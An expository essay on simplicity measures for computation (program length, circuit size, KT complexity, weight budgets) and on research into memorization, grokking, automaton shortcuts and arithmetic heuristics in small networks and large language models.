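Suppose a 1,000-bit program answers a yes-or-no question about a 20-bit input by searching. It tries a million candidate solutions, spends 1,000 steps checking each one, for a total of 10^9 steps, and answers yes if any of them works. A table could instead store the program's answers to all 2^20 inputs.

The search is far simpler by program length, since it takes 1,000 bits and the table takes about a million. But the table needs a much smaller circuit. With t = 10^9, the search takes t log2 t gates, or about 3 × 10^10, ignoring constant factors, while the table takes about 52,000, nearly 600,000 times fewer.

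If the inputs have 60 bits and the search still takes 10^9 steps, its circuit stays at about 3 × 10^10 gates, but the table grows to 2^60/60, or about 2 × 10^16 gates. The search now does better on both measures.

In general, the unrolled search is smaller than the table when

t log2 t < 2^n / n,

which is roughly when t is less than 2^n/n². For 20-bit inputs, only searches of up to about 4,300 steps meet this condition. For 60-bit inputs, the limit is about 4 × 10^14 steps. A search of 10^9 steps becomes the smaller option at about 41 bits. The constant factors matter little here, because the table nearly doubles with each extra input bit. If unrolling took 100 times as many gates, the crossover would move by only about seven bits.

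The estimate of t log t applies to machines that move along tapes, while ordinary computers can jump straight to any memory address. For such computers, Williams cites constructions that describe a run of t steps with a logical formula of size about t log^4 t. For 10^9 steps this is about 8 × 10^14, still well below the table for 60-bit inputs. (A formula that checks a run is not quite the same as a circuit that carries it out, so the comparison is only a rough one.)

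An informal version of the crossover appears in debates about whether the smallest circuit for a task could be deceptive. It allows t² gates for unrolling a search of t steps, and concludes that searching and memorizing need circuits of about the same size whenever the search takes exponential time. That is too coarse, because exponential functions can grow at very different rates. For n = 60, a search that takes 2^(0.7n) steps runs for 2^42 steps and unrolls into about 2 × 10^14 gates, roughly a hundredth of the table's size. Allowing t² gates would raise the estimate to about 2 × 10^25 and make the table look smaller. The two circuits are actually about the same size when the number of steps is close to the number of possible inputs. A brute-force search through all 2^n candidates of n bits therefore needs a larger circuit than the table, while a search that skips most of them can need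 a smaller one.

The crossover compares only two ways of building the circuit. The search and the table compute the same function, but its smallest circuit may be neither of them, since it can exploit any regularity in the answers. Every 20-bit function, including this one, has a circuit of at most 160,000 gates. A million coin flips would take about 50,000 gates or more, so gate counts do little to distinguish them from the search's answers. Program length distinguishes them easily, since the search's answers take 1,000 bits and the coin flips take about a million.

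### A prior based on circuit size

Wyeth and Sturtivant turned gate counts into a prior, much as Solomonoff had done with program lengths. They write a function of n bits as a string x of its 2^n answers. The "index complexity" of x is the size of the smallest circuit that takes a position in the string and outputs the bit at that position:

I(x) = min { |c| : circuit c computes x }.

To draw a function from the prior, choose a number of gates g with probability ν(g), and then choose one of the circuits with g gates, each with equal probability. Wyeth and Sturtivant had in mind a ν that halves with each extra gate. The prior weight of x is the chance of drawing a circuit that computes it,

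μ(x) = Σ ν(|c|) / |C_|c||,

where the sum covers every circuit c that computes x and |C_g| is the number of circuits with g gates. A function gains weight from having a small circuit and also from having many different circuits.

For prediction, they study a simpler rule that considers only the smallest circuits. The predictor sees the answers one at a time, finds the smallest circuit that fits those seen so far, and uses it to predict the next one. If every smallest circuit predicts wrongly, the next circuit must have at least one more gate. The size starts at zero and never exceeds I(x), so the predictor makes at most I(x) such errors. Hard-coding a wrongly predicted answer adds at most 2n gates, so the size can reach I(x) only after at least I(x)/(2n) such errors. For a function of 16 bits whose smallest circuit has 88 gates, the predictor makes between 3 and 88 such errors on 65,536 answers.

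This bound resembles the one for program-based learning, where the excess error is at most K bits. But it leaves out ties, in which the smallest circuits give different outputs and the predictor has to guess. Wyeth and Sturtivant show that the number of ties is at most the number of functions with circuits of size I(x) or less. By their estimate of the number of circuits, this bound exceeds 65,536, the number of possible 16-bit inputs, once the circuit has two gates. They prove that the predictor is almost always right only in the limit of long tables, and only if ν stays constant as the tables grow. For a table of any practical size, only the bound on errors is informative.

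Unlike Solomonoff's prior, the circuit-size prior doesn't depend on a choice of universal machine. Circuits also always finish, so a computer with enough time could find I(x) by trying every circuit in order of size. But each input length needs its own prior, because circuits are a non-uniform model. Wyeth and Sturtivant believe that deep learning is a search over circuits, and they propose experiments to test whether it samples functions according to their prior. Their theorems are about the prior itself and do not show that training follows it.

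### Adding running time to program length

It is also possible to keep programs and charge for their running time. Allender, Buhrman and colleagues (2005), in *Power from Random Strings*, study a measure called KT complexity. Fix a universal machine U that can jump to any position in a description d. Then

KT(x) = min { |d| + t : given d and any i, U finds the i-th bit of x within t steps }.

The machine needs to find only one bit at a time, so t can be much smaller than the length of x. For a lookup table, d contains the whole table and finding an entry takes very few steps. Allender and colleagues show that KT(x) is at most the length of x plus a constant multiple of the logarithm of that length. Leonid Levin's older measure, Kt, adds log t instead of t.

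For 20-bit inputs, whether the search or the table scores lower depends on how heavily the measure counts running time. Levin's Kt adds only the logarithm of the running time, so the search scores about 1,000 + 30 = 1,030 and the table about a million, almost the same gap as under program length alone. KT adds the full running time, so the search scores slightly over 10^9 and the table still about a million. Above about 30 bits, where the table also reaches 10^9, the search scores lower under KT. Under circuit size, the table stays smaller until about 41 bits, because a table for n-bit inputs takes n times fewer gates than bits, and unrolling the search into a circuit multiplies its t steps by log t.

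Allender and colleagues prove that KT and circuit size can never drift very far apart. Up to constant factors,

Size(x) ≤ KT(x)² (KT(x)² + log |x|) and KT(x) ≤ Size(x)² (log Size(x) + log log |x|).

Allender and van Melkebeek later clarified in *A Comment Regarding KT and Circuit Size* that this holds only if "size" includes the input gates. Otherwise, a string of n zeros would be a counterexample. A constant-size circuit can output 0 at every position, but for infinitely many n the description needs about log n bits to specify where the string ends.

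The theorem connects the two measures for questions about polynomial growth, but it does not determine which is larger in a given case. The fourth power also allows a large gap between them at realistic sizes. If KT is a million, the first inequality permits a circuit with 10^24 gates. Wyeth and Sturtivant suspect that KT and index complexity capture slightly different ideas.

### Programs too deep for one forward pass

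None of these measures includes depth, which matters because a forward pass has a fixed number of layers. A lookup table needs little depth. With two-input gates, a table with 20-bit inputs has a depth of less than 30, because the AND gates that recognize an input and the OR gates that combine the results can both be arranged as trees. A program that runs for 10^9 steps, however, may need to carry them out in order.

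A circuit's depth can be somewhat smaller than the number of steps it simulates. Williams proves in *Parallelizing Time With Polynomial Circuits* that a circuit of depth proportional to d can simulate t steps if its size may grow like a power of t times 2^(O(t/d)). With polynomial size, this method reduces the depth to about t/log t, which for 10^9 steps is still more than 30 million, ignoring constants. Reducing the depth to 10,000 for the same run would multiply the size by something like 2^100,000.

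These figures are for a method that works on any program, but a particular program may allow a much shallower circuit. In the search through a million candidates, for example, the checks do not depend on one another, so a circuit can run them all at once and combine the results in about 20 more levels. Each check still takes 1,000 sequential steps, which is a lot for a network with 100 layers. The parallel version also needs a million copies of the checking circuit. A transformer applies the same weights at every position in the text, so it can spread copies over many positions, but within one position it would need separate weights for each copy. If each candidate depended on the result of the one before, as when a search improves a solution step by step, the circuit could not simply run the checks in parallel.

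For 20-bit inputs, limited depth is therefore another reason to use the table. For 60-bit inputs, a long serial search is too deep for a forward pass, and the table is too large for any existing network. The network needs either another shallow method or more depth, which it can gain by writing out intermediate steps, as in Li and colleagues' construction.

### Storing the same facts twice

Even in a short computation, a network needs extra weights to repeat a step. In *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling*, Johnston, Sanz and Belrose (2025) studied questions such as "Who is Bob's mother's boss?", which require two lookups. A program can store each person's relations once and use the same lookup twice. A forward pass cannot return to an earlier layer, so after finding Bob's mother, the network needs a second copy of the facts in later layers to find her boss.

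With 10,000 people and 17 relations, each answer takes about 13.3 bits (log2 10,000). One copy of all the relations takes about 2.3 million bits, and two copies take 4.5 million. Storing every two-step answer separately takes 38 million bits.

Johnston and colleagues trained networks with 250,000 to 15 million parameters on questions about fictional people, including two-step questions that go through an intermediate person, and estimated how much information the networks had stored. The estimates were more consistent with networks storing two copies of each fact than with their storing one copy or memorizing each two-step answer separately. When the networks wrote down the intermediate person first, the estimates suggested a single copy, presumably because the second lookup could then use the same layers as the first. The networks' answers to held-out questions were also consistent with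 this explanation, but the researchers could not find the intermediate person in the networks' internal activity and did not consider the measurements conclusive. They also got some very small networks stuck memorizing each two-step answer separately, even though combining lookups would have given better results.

A transformer needs extra weights to repeat a computation across layers, as a circuit needs extra gates, but it can reuse the same weights across positions in the text. It therefore falls between a program and a circuit, and a loop requires extra weights only if the network can't run it across positions.

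### A weight budget fixed in advance

The common argument that lookup tables take few resources is strongest when applied to a network's weights. A program grows with each entry, but a network with a trillion weights stays that size whether or not it stores anything in them. An entry that fits into unused weights therefore increases neither the network's size nor its running time.

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured this budget by training language models on random sequences, which contain no general pattern to learn and whose information content is known exactly. They calculated how much a model had stored by subtracting the number of bits needed to encode the sequences using its predictions from that information content. As the training set grew, the total stored rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter for GPT-type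 models. Doubling the precision of the weights from 16 to 32 bits raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter, so most of the bits in a weight do not store training data.

Other measurements are lower. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an earlier estimate of about 2 bits per parameter for synthetic facts, and Johnston and colleagues got about 1.6 for questions that require one lookup. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) found about 0.8 bits per parameter for small transformers that memorized random labels. The figures depend on the data, the architecture and the length of training, but in each case capacity grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters.

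At 3.6 bits per parameter, the complete table for 20-bit inputs would take about 290,000 parameters, less than a millionth of a trillion-parameter network. The unrolled search would take about 10^11 parameters if each gate needed three. The table for 60-bit inputs would take about 3 × 10^17 parameters, or about 300,000 networks of a trillion parameters each.

Morris and colleagues found that models trained on real text memorized individual examples until their capacity was full. With more data, the models stored less about individual examples and relied more on patterns that many examples share. Large language models are far past that point. Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, which at 3.6 bits per parameter has a capacity of about 0.002 bits per token. Such a model can add an entry for an exception only by displacing something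 else, so the exception has to lower the training loss more than whatever it displaces. A passage that appears thousands of times in the data may do so, while a sentence that appears once usually will not.

Even when a network has room for an entry, weight decay penalizes the weights that encode it, and by the padding argument, using up spare weights lowers a function's prior weight. Storing the entry also takes training time. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) measured the capacity of LoRA adapters, small sets of extra weights that developers train while leaving the original model unchanged. One adapter stored about 2 bits per parameter, but on several other models, the measured storage for the largest data sets was zero after 16,000 steps. Those adapters had learned the overall statistics of the random tokens but no single sequence well enough to count as stored. *Incompressible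 Knowledge Probes* cites an estimate that memorizing every fact in Wikidata, a large public database, would take about a trillion parameters and 100 passes through the data.

The claim that networks need few resources to implement lookup tables therefore holds for small tables in networks with spare capacity and enough training. It fails for tables over long inputs, which are too large for any network's weights to hold, and it is doubtful for models with far more training data than they can store. The table below applies each measure to the 10^9-step search and to the lookup table with the same answers, ignoring constant factors.

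| Measure | Search, 20-bit inputs | Table, 20-bit inputs | Cheaper at 60 bits | What counts as simple |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Program length | 1,000 bits | 10^6 bits | Search | Any behaviour with a short description, however slow |
| Levin's Kt | 1,030 | 10^6 | Search | Short descriptions, with a small penalty for time |
| KT | 10^9 | 10^6 | Search | Short descriptions that give each answer quickly |
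| Circuit size | 3 × 10^10 gates | 5 × 10^4 gates | Search | Behaviour that takes few operations, and any function of few input bits |
| Weight budget of 10^12, one forward pass | 10^11 weights, but probably too deep | 3 × 10^5 weights | Neither fits | Any shallow computation that fits into spare weights |

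## Stored answers, general rules and length-specific shortcuts in small trained networks

Training small networks on arithmetic directly tests whether training tends to produce a lookup table or a general rule, because the weights can hold either. On addition, these networks often store the training answers first, then learn a rule if they see enough examples. On tasks with long inputs, they tend to learn a shallow method that works at the training lengths but fails on longer inputs.

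### Addition modulo 113

In modular arithmetic, numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock, so 100 + 50 is 37 modulo 113. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers on tables of such operations, mostly modulo 97, and withheld part of each table for testing. Each number was a separate symbol, so the network could not use its digits. In one run, a network trained on half of the division table fitted the training data within 1,000 steps. Its accuracy on the withheld entries stayed near chance until about step 100,000 and took close to a million steps to become nearly perfect. Power and colleagues named this delayed improvement grokking.

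The delay grew quickly as the training data shrank. When the networks learned to compose permutations of five objects from 25 to 30 per cent of the table, removing another 1 per cent of the data lengthened the median learning time by 40 to 50 per cent. The networks failed to learn some operations, such as x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, and only memorized the training examples even when given 95 per cent of the table.

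In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113 and worked out what it learned. They trained it on 30 per cent (about 3,830) of the 113² = 12,769 possible pairs. The network soon got every training pair right, and after about 10,000 passes through the data it got nearly all the other pairs right too.

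Each answer takes log2 113, or about 6.8 bits, so the complete table takes 87,000 bits and the training answers take 26,000. The network has about 227,000 weights, based on the dimensions that Nanda and colleagues give. Even at 0.8 bits per weight, the lowest of the capacity estimates for small transformers, it could hold about 180,000 bits. That is about twice the size of the complete table, so a shortage of space did not force the network to learn a rule.

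The rule is far simpler than the table, both as a program and as a circuit. A program only has to add the numbers and subtract 113 if the result is 113 or more. A circuit can do the same with 187 gates: 77 to add two 7-bit numbers, 88 to subtract 113 and 22 to choose between the two results. A table of 87,000 random bits almost always needs at least 4,500 gates, by the counting argument for circuits.

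The network's own rule uses trigonometry. It places each number n on a circle at the angle 2πkn/113, where the whole number k is a frequency. Adding two numbers then amounts to adding two angles, which the attention and feed-forward parts do with the standard formulas for the sine and cosine of a sum. Each possible answer c gets a score that is roughly a weighted version of

Σ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113),

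where the sum runs over five frequencies, 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. For the right answer, a + b − c is 0 or 113, so every cosine is 1. One frequency would leave close rivals. At frequency 14, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998, because 14 × 8 = 112 is almost a full turn. If all five frequencies have equal weight, the right answer scores 5 and the answer that is off by 8 scores only about 1.4.

Nanda and colleagues tested this explanation by deleting parts of the network's output. Deleting any one of the five frequencies made the predictions much worse, while deleting everything except those five reduced the loss, the measure of error that training minimizes, by 70 per cent.

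They also used the frequencies to track how the rule developed. The network memorized the training pairs during the first 1,400 passes. It gradually built the trigonometric rule between passes 1,400 and 9,400, but its test accuracy stayed low because the stored answers still spoiled its output on unfamiliar pairs. Between passes 9,400 and 14,000, the stored answers faded and the test accuracy jumped.

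### Efficiency and the critical dataset size

Since the stored answers already fit the training data, something other than accuracy on those data must favour the rule. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, propose that the rule needs a smaller weight norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. Training with weight decay minimizes

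prediction loss + (α/2) · (weight norm)²,

where α sets the strength of the decay. Once a network gets every training pair right, it can still reduce the prediction loss by becoming more confident, which usually requires larger weights. If the rule reaches the same confidence with a smaller norm, training can lower the total by strengthening the rule and weakening the stored answers. Varma and colleagues call the rule the more "efficient" circuit. (They use "circuit" for any mechanism inside a network, not for a Boolean circuit.)

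Each new example adds to the list of stored answers, but the rule already covers it. The norm needed to memorize should therefore rise with the number of examples, while the norm needed for the rule stays the same. The two are equal at some critical dataset size. Weight decay favours the stored answers below that size and the rule above it. Delayed generalization appears only if the network also learns the rule more slowly than it memorizes.

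To test this, Varma and colleagues measured each mechanism separately on addition modulo 113. They trained some networks on random answers, which leave no rule to learn, and selected others whose output came almost entirely from the trigonometric rule. At a given level of confidence, the norm rose with the number of examples in the memorizing networks and stayed flat in the networks with the rule. But the runs varied widely, and the most efficient memorizing networks needed a smaller norm than some networks with the rule.

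The theory also predicts that a network can lose a rule it has already learned. Varma and colleagues trained networks on all 12,769 pairs until they answered perfectly, then continued training on a small subset. When the subset was small enough, test accuracy fell almost to zero, even though the network still got the training pairs right. They called this "ungrokking". Difficulty in finding the rule cannot explain the result, because the network had already learned it and it fitted every remaining example. The subset size below which accuracy collapsed was also nearly the same at different strengths of weight decay. The theory predicts this because the strength doesn't affect which mechanism needs the smaller norm.

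Near the critical training-set size, the two mechanisms might coexist. In at least six of 200 runs with between 1,500 and 2,050 training pairs, the network ended up generalizing only partly, and one of these networks reached 83 per cent test accuracy. Varma and colleagues had considered this outcome possible, but their theory did not strictly require it.

The threshold depends on the network's starting weights. Networks that had already learned the rule fell to about 70 per cent accuracy when trained further on subsets of 800 to 1,000 pairs, while a network starting from random weights reached that accuracy with about 2,000. Varma and colleagues therefore call a single critical size "an oversimplified concept".

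Program-length and circuit-size priors both favor a list of answers when it is short and the rule when the list would be long, but they put the crossover at smaller datasets than those observed in trained networks. A 300-bit program, which is ample for modular addition, is shorter than a list of 45 answers, even if the list omits the input pairs. Circuits of 187 gates can encode at most about 2,750 bits, so most lists of more than 400 random answers need a larger circuit. The networks that lost the rule did so at around 800 to 1,000 answers, or 5,500 to 6,800 bits. The trigonometric rule therefore requires about as much weight norm as several thousand bits of stored answers. The comparison is rough, but it suggests that the networks' measure of simplicity differs from both program length and circuit size.

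*The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking* (2024) tracked program length more directly, by measuring how small the network's weights could be compressed as training went on. The compressed size, a rough upper bound on program length, rose while the network memorized and fell when it generalized. That fits a program-length prior, but a network that had switched to a smaller circuit would probably also compress better, so the result doesn't distinguish between the two priors.

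### Generalizing without weight decay

Weight decay can't be the whole explanation, because Power and colleagues used none in the division run that took a million steps. Varma and colleagues concede that their account is incomplete for this reason, and speculate that gradient descent itself also favours the rule. Nanda and colleagues' networks, however, did not generalize without weight decay or some other regularization.

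Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, found that rounding errors explain many of the failures to find a general rule. After a network has fitted its training data, it can keep reducing the loss by multiplying all its output scores by a growing factor, without changing any answer. The softmax function exponentiates those scores and adds them up. If the right answer scores 20 higher than each wrong answer, each wrong answer's term is only about e^(−20), or 2 × 10^(−9), times the right answer's. In 32-bit arithmetic, adding a number that small to 1 leaves 1 unchanged, so the computer records a loss of exactly zero. The right answer then no longer contributes to the gradient, and learning stops before the network has found the rule.

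To prevent this, Prieto and colleagues replaced the exponential with a function that grows only linearly for positive scores. Networks trained on 40 per cent of the pairs modulo 113 then generalized without any regularization, while their weight norm grew substantially. In another experiment, they removed the part of each update that only scaled up the scores, which eliminated most of the delay. These experiments show that neither weight decay nor a falling norm is necessary for grokking. They also suggest that weight decay often helps by keeping the scores small enough for floating-point arithmetic to work.

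Other penalties can replace weight decay. In *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters*, Notsawo, Dumas and Rabusseau (2025) penalized either the sum of the absolute values of the weights, which favours having few nonzero weights, or the nuclear norm, which favours matrices built from a few simple components. Both led to grokking on addition modulo 97. The ordinary weight norm could rise while the network generalized, and the delay before generalization was inversely proportional to the learning rate times the penalty strength. This revises Varma and colleagues' account but keeps its logic, since the general rule can have a lower penalty than memorization under several measures, including the ordinary norm.

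Singh, Belilovsky and Aljundi (2025), in *When Data Falls Short*, reject weight decay and falling norms as primary explanations. They trained a teacher network on arithmetic modulo 113, then used its output probabilities to train a student network on arithmetic modulo 107. With 20 per cent of the pairs, the student generalized even without weight decay and while its norm rose. Networks trained without a teacher failed to generalize, with or without weight decay. This shows that the critical size depends on more than the number of examples. The result is weaker evidence against the efficiency account, because the teacher's probabilities carry information about the operation that the bare answers lack.

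The amount of weight decay strongly affects whether a network generalizes. *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026) trained a network of 12,000 parameters on 80 per cent of the sums modulo 10. The network generalized in 20 per cent of runs without weight decay, in 90 per cent with a decay of 0.1, and in none with a decay of 1, which prevented learning. In *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026), which used addition modulo 31, none of the five runs without weight decay generalized within 15,000 passes, but every run with a moderate amount did. However, in *Intrinsic Task Symmetry Drives Generalization in Algorithmic Tasks* (2026), a two-layer network trained on 80 per cent of the pairs reached perfect test accuracy without weight decay.

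Generalization without weight decay may also be less stable. *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026) describes a feed-forward network that generalized and then, much later, lost its test accuracy, a change the paper calls "anti-grokking". With a small amount of weight decay, test accuracy stayed at its peak.

### Memorizing faster than learning the rule

*Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026) partly supports Varma and colleagues. It tracked 20 runs, 14 of which had a clear delay, and in all 14 the norm was lower when the network generalized than when it had finished memorizing. But the drop in the norm and the generalization could occur together without one causing the other.

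Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026), in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, tested for causation by rescaling the weights after every step to hold the norm at a chosen value. Their networks learned modular addition at every value tested within 15 per cent of the usual norm at generalization, but took longer at higher norms. The waiting time grew roughly in proportion to e^(7.5ρ), where ρ is the norm divided by its usual value, so holding the norm 10 per cent higher about doubled the wait. Stopping an experiment too early can therefore make a slow run look like a failure. The effect changed in networks with layer normalization, a common component that rescales internal values and so weakens the link between weight size and the network's output.

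Generalization can also come late because the useful signal is weak. Gning and Dohmatob (2026), in *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon*, analysed a model with one input that always reveals the answer but has a small amplitude ε, and hundreds of others that are noise. The model quickly fits most of the training data through chance correlations in the noise, but takes a time proportional to 1/ε to learn to use the informative input. It generalizes late even without weight decay, and too much decay can prevent it from reaching the target accuracy. The model is simple enough to solve mathematically, but its informative input is isolated from the start, whereas a network that learns modular addition has to construct its frequencies.

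Networks don't always memorize before they generalize. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* compared the time small transformers needed to learn division with the time they needed to memorize an equal amount of random information. Small networks generalized with no delay, even when they had enough capacity to store all the training answers. Memorizing takes longer when the answers fill more of a network's capacity. According to a formula fitted to the paper's measurements, random answers take about 3,100 passes to memorize if they fill half the capacity and 37 if they fill a tenth.

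As the networks grew, memorizing sped up more than learning the rule did, and grokking began at roughly the size where memorizing became the faster of the two. A larger modulus makes the table bigger and slower to memorize. The researchers predicted from their measurements that above a modulus of about 168, no network of any size would consistently show grokking, and they found none that did at 197 and 199. Spare weights therefore made networks more likely to memorize first but did not stop them from learning the rule afterwards.

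All these experiments use inputs of a fixed size, with a separate symbol for each number. A network that has learned to add modulo 113 has no symbol for 114 and cannot add under another modulus. The experiments can show that training tends to produce a compact rule rather than a table, but not whether that rule is more like a program for inputs of every length or a circuit for a single length.

### Composing the steps of an automaton

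Tasks with longer sequences do allow that comparison. A finite automaton reads symbols one at a time and is always in one of a fixed number of states. If q_t is its state after t symbols and σ_t is the t-th symbol, then

q_t = δ(q_(t−1), σ_t),

where δ is a fixed table of transitions. The parity automaton has two states, even and odd. A 1 switches the state and a 0 leaves it alone. A program can apply δ in a loop, but a transformer with 16 layers cannot carry out 100 such steps one after another in a single forward pass.

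Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) proved in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* that a transformer can simulate a finite automaton without processing the input one symbol at a time. Each symbol defines a function from old states to new ones, and composing two such functions gives a third. The grouping doesn't affect the result, so the network can combine neighbouring pairs first, then pairs of pairs, and so on. After j layers, each combined function covers 2^j symbols, so T symbols take about log2 T layers. The width of the network depends on the number of states, not on T.

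Parity takes three layers for the input 10110100. The only two functions are "switch" (S) and "keep" (K). Combining two functions gives S if exactly one of them is S, and K otherwise.

| Stage | Functions |
| --- | --- |
| Input | S K S S K S K K |
| After layer 1 | S K S K |
| After layer 2 | S S |
| After layer 3 | K |

The final K means the automaton ends in the state where it started, which is correct because the input has four ones. To get the state after every symbol, each position combines its own function with the function 1 place earlier, then 2, then 4. After three layers, each position covers up to eight symbols. With a ninth symbol, the last position would miss the first symbol unless the network had a fourth layer.

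Some automata have even shallower shortcuts. For parity, a single layer of attention can count the ones, and the feed-forward part can then look up whether the count is odd. Liu and colleagues prove that for every "solvable" automaton, the number of layers needed depends on the number of states but not on T, although the network may have to be extremely wide. Kenneth Krohn and John Rhodes proved in the 1960s that these automata can be broken down into counters that wrap around and memory cells that can be overwritten, much as whole numbers can be broken down into primes.

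The standard exception is an automaton that tracks every possible rearrangement of five objects. A network of constant depth and polynomial width cannot simulate this automaton on long inputs unless TC0 equals NC1, the class of problems solvable by circuits of logarithmic depth with two-input gates. Theorists conjecture that the two classes differ.

Shortcuts can contain small lookup tables. In a proof in *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026), the network processes an automaton's components one after another. Between components, the feed-forward part uses a finite table to turn the results so far into inputs for the next component. The table depends on the automaton but does not grow with the sequence, so the construction is still a general rule.

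### Longer inputs and unusual counts

Liu and colleagues then tested whether ordinary training finds shortcuts. They trained transformers with 1 to 16 layers on 19 automata, using random sequences of 100 symbols. For every automaton, the best of 20 runs got more than 99 per cent of the states right on new sequences, even for the rearrangements of five objects. The networks were trained on at most a million sequences, and even two symbols allow about 10^30, so they cannot have relied on a table of whole sequences. However, training was unstable, and many runs did worse.

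The networks had not learned the automata exactly. When the share of ones in the parity inputs moved away from the 50 per cent used in training, accuracy fell, mostly because of errors on sequences with unusual numbers of ones. One would expect these errors from a network that counts the ones and then looks up whether the count is odd. In a million random sequences of 100 bits, a count above 75 almost never occurs, so training gives such a network almost no information about those entries in its table. Liu and colleagues found attention patterns that matched their proposed shortcuts, but they did not fully reverse-engineer the networks.

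Accuracy also fell sharply on sequences longer than those in the training data, partly because the later position numbers had never appeared there. Randomly shifting the position numbers during training helped, but neither that nor removing them solved the problem. An LSTM, a recurrent network that updates a stored state after each symbol, stayed perfectly accurate in the same tests. It also learned more reliably when the training data revealed only some of the states.

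Liu and colleagues got the same behaviour from a transformer by training it to output each state before computing the next and biasing its attention towards recent tokens. It then worked step by step and stayed accurate on longer inputs and unusual counts.

Later work confirms that transformers track states by shortcuts. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) trained and fine-tuned language models to follow a set of objects through a series of rearrangements, and looked for several possible methods in their internal activity. The models combined groups of neighbouring rearrangements, as in Liu and colleagues' logarithmic shortcut, rather than simulating them one by one. Some first computed whether the overall rearrangement took an even or odd number of swaps, which rules out half of the 120 possible arrangements of five objects, and then used the grouping method to choose among the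 rest.

*Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* (Siems, Grazzi and colleagues, 2026) presented the same kind of task as computer code, in which variables change places and occasional print statements reveal their values. Linear recurrent networks that can track states did well, while transformers still failed. However, linear networks could do worse than nonlinear recurrent networks when the code did not fully determine what each step did.

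### Depth, circuit size and program length

Explaining why transformers learn shortcuts requires considering circuit depth as well as size. To compute the parity of 100 bits, a chain that follows the automaton step by step uses 99 exclusive-or operations and produces every intermediate state. The doubling method also needs 99 operations if only the final answer matters, but 573 if it has to produce every state. A prior that counted only gates would therefore not favor the shortcut. But the chain is 99 operations deep, while the doubling method needs only seven layers. A shallow transformer cannot run the chain, and the doubling method's extra operations require few extra weights because the network uses the same weights at every position.

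If a transformer fails on inputs longer than those it was trained on, that is evidence against a prior that favors short programs for the functions it computes in one forward pass. If the training inputs have at most 100 symbols, a program that loops until the input ends and one that stops working after 100 symbols both fit the data, and the first is at least as short. The failure is compatible with a prior that favors small circuits for inputs of length 100, because that prior implies nothing about inputs of length 101.

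Neither prior explains the errors on unusual counts, because they occur at the same length as the training data. Exact parity has both a short program and a small circuit, and a rule that fails above 75 ones is no simpler on either measure. The architecture probably causes these errors, because attention adds up the ones easily but standard feed-forward units have no simple way to tell odd counts from even ones. Liu and colleagues note that units computing a periodic function, such as a sine, would remove the need to store an answer for each count.

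Transformers that write down each state behave more as a program-length prior would predict, since they can reuse the same weights at every step and continue on longer inputs. But their training data spelled out the intermediate states, so the experiment shows that a transformer can learn a loop from such data and is weaker evidence about whether it would learn one without them.

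## Lookup tables inside large language models

In schoolbook addition, children memorize a lookup table of the 100 sums of two single digits, then use it in every column. This small table covers one part of the computation, whereas a table of whole answers would need an entry for every pair of numbers. Researchers have found both kinds of storage in large language models. Models recite some passages word for word, which is close to storing whole answers. For arithmetic, the evidence suggests that models combine many small tables.

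### Arithmetic from partial rules

A model that has to answer "226 − 68 =" in a single forward pass cannot write down the borrowing steps. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) examines what Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J do instead, with no extra training in arithmetic. It concentrates on Llama3-8B, which has a single token for each whole number up to 1,000, so the question takes four tokens and the answer takes one.

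They ran the model on one problem, replaced the output of one component with its output on another problem, such as "21 + 17 =", and measured how the probabilities of the two answers changed. A few attention heads, the parallel units that make up the attention part of a layer, copied the numbers and the operator to the final position. Feed-forward parts in the second half of the network then produced the answer there. When every other component was fixed at its average output, the model kept 96 per cent of its performance, measured by the score of the right answer.

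The same method identified the important neurons in the feed-forward parts. A neuron compares the incoming vector with one list of weights to get its activation, then multiplies a second list by that activation and adds the result to the output. It resembles a row in a table, where the first list determines which inputs it responds to and the second determines which answers it makes more likely. About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5 per cent, were enough to get the answers right.

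Most of these neurons followed recognizable rules. One was active when the result of a subtraction was between 150 and 180, and raised the scores of the numbers in that range. Others responded to a digit pattern, a particular remainder or two equal numbers. Nikankin and colleagues wrote a program that compared the inputs that most activated a neuron with the inputs each rule covers, and counted an overlap above 60 per cent as a match. It matched 91 per cent of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation to at least one rule.

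Several simple rules can together identify the answer to 226 − 68, though none can alone. One rule limits the answer to the range from 150 to 180, which contains 31 numbers. A second selects numbers ending in 8, leaving 158, 168 and 178, and a third selects 158 because it has remainder 2 when divided by 3. The neurons in a language model raise the scores of candidates instead of eliminating them, so the answer comes from many small increases. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics".

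To test whether the rules cause the answers, the researchers switched off all the neurons for one rule at a time. Accuracy on problems the rule covers fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95 per cent, and by less on other problems. Switching off neurons from several rules that fit the same problem reduced accuracy much more. In Pythia-6.9B, switching off 25 such neurons per layer was enough to bring accuracy close to zero.

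The model's errors also fit this account, and a program for subtraction would not make them. On problems Llama3-8B got wrong, slightly more neurons matched than on problems it got right, but together they gave the right answer less support.

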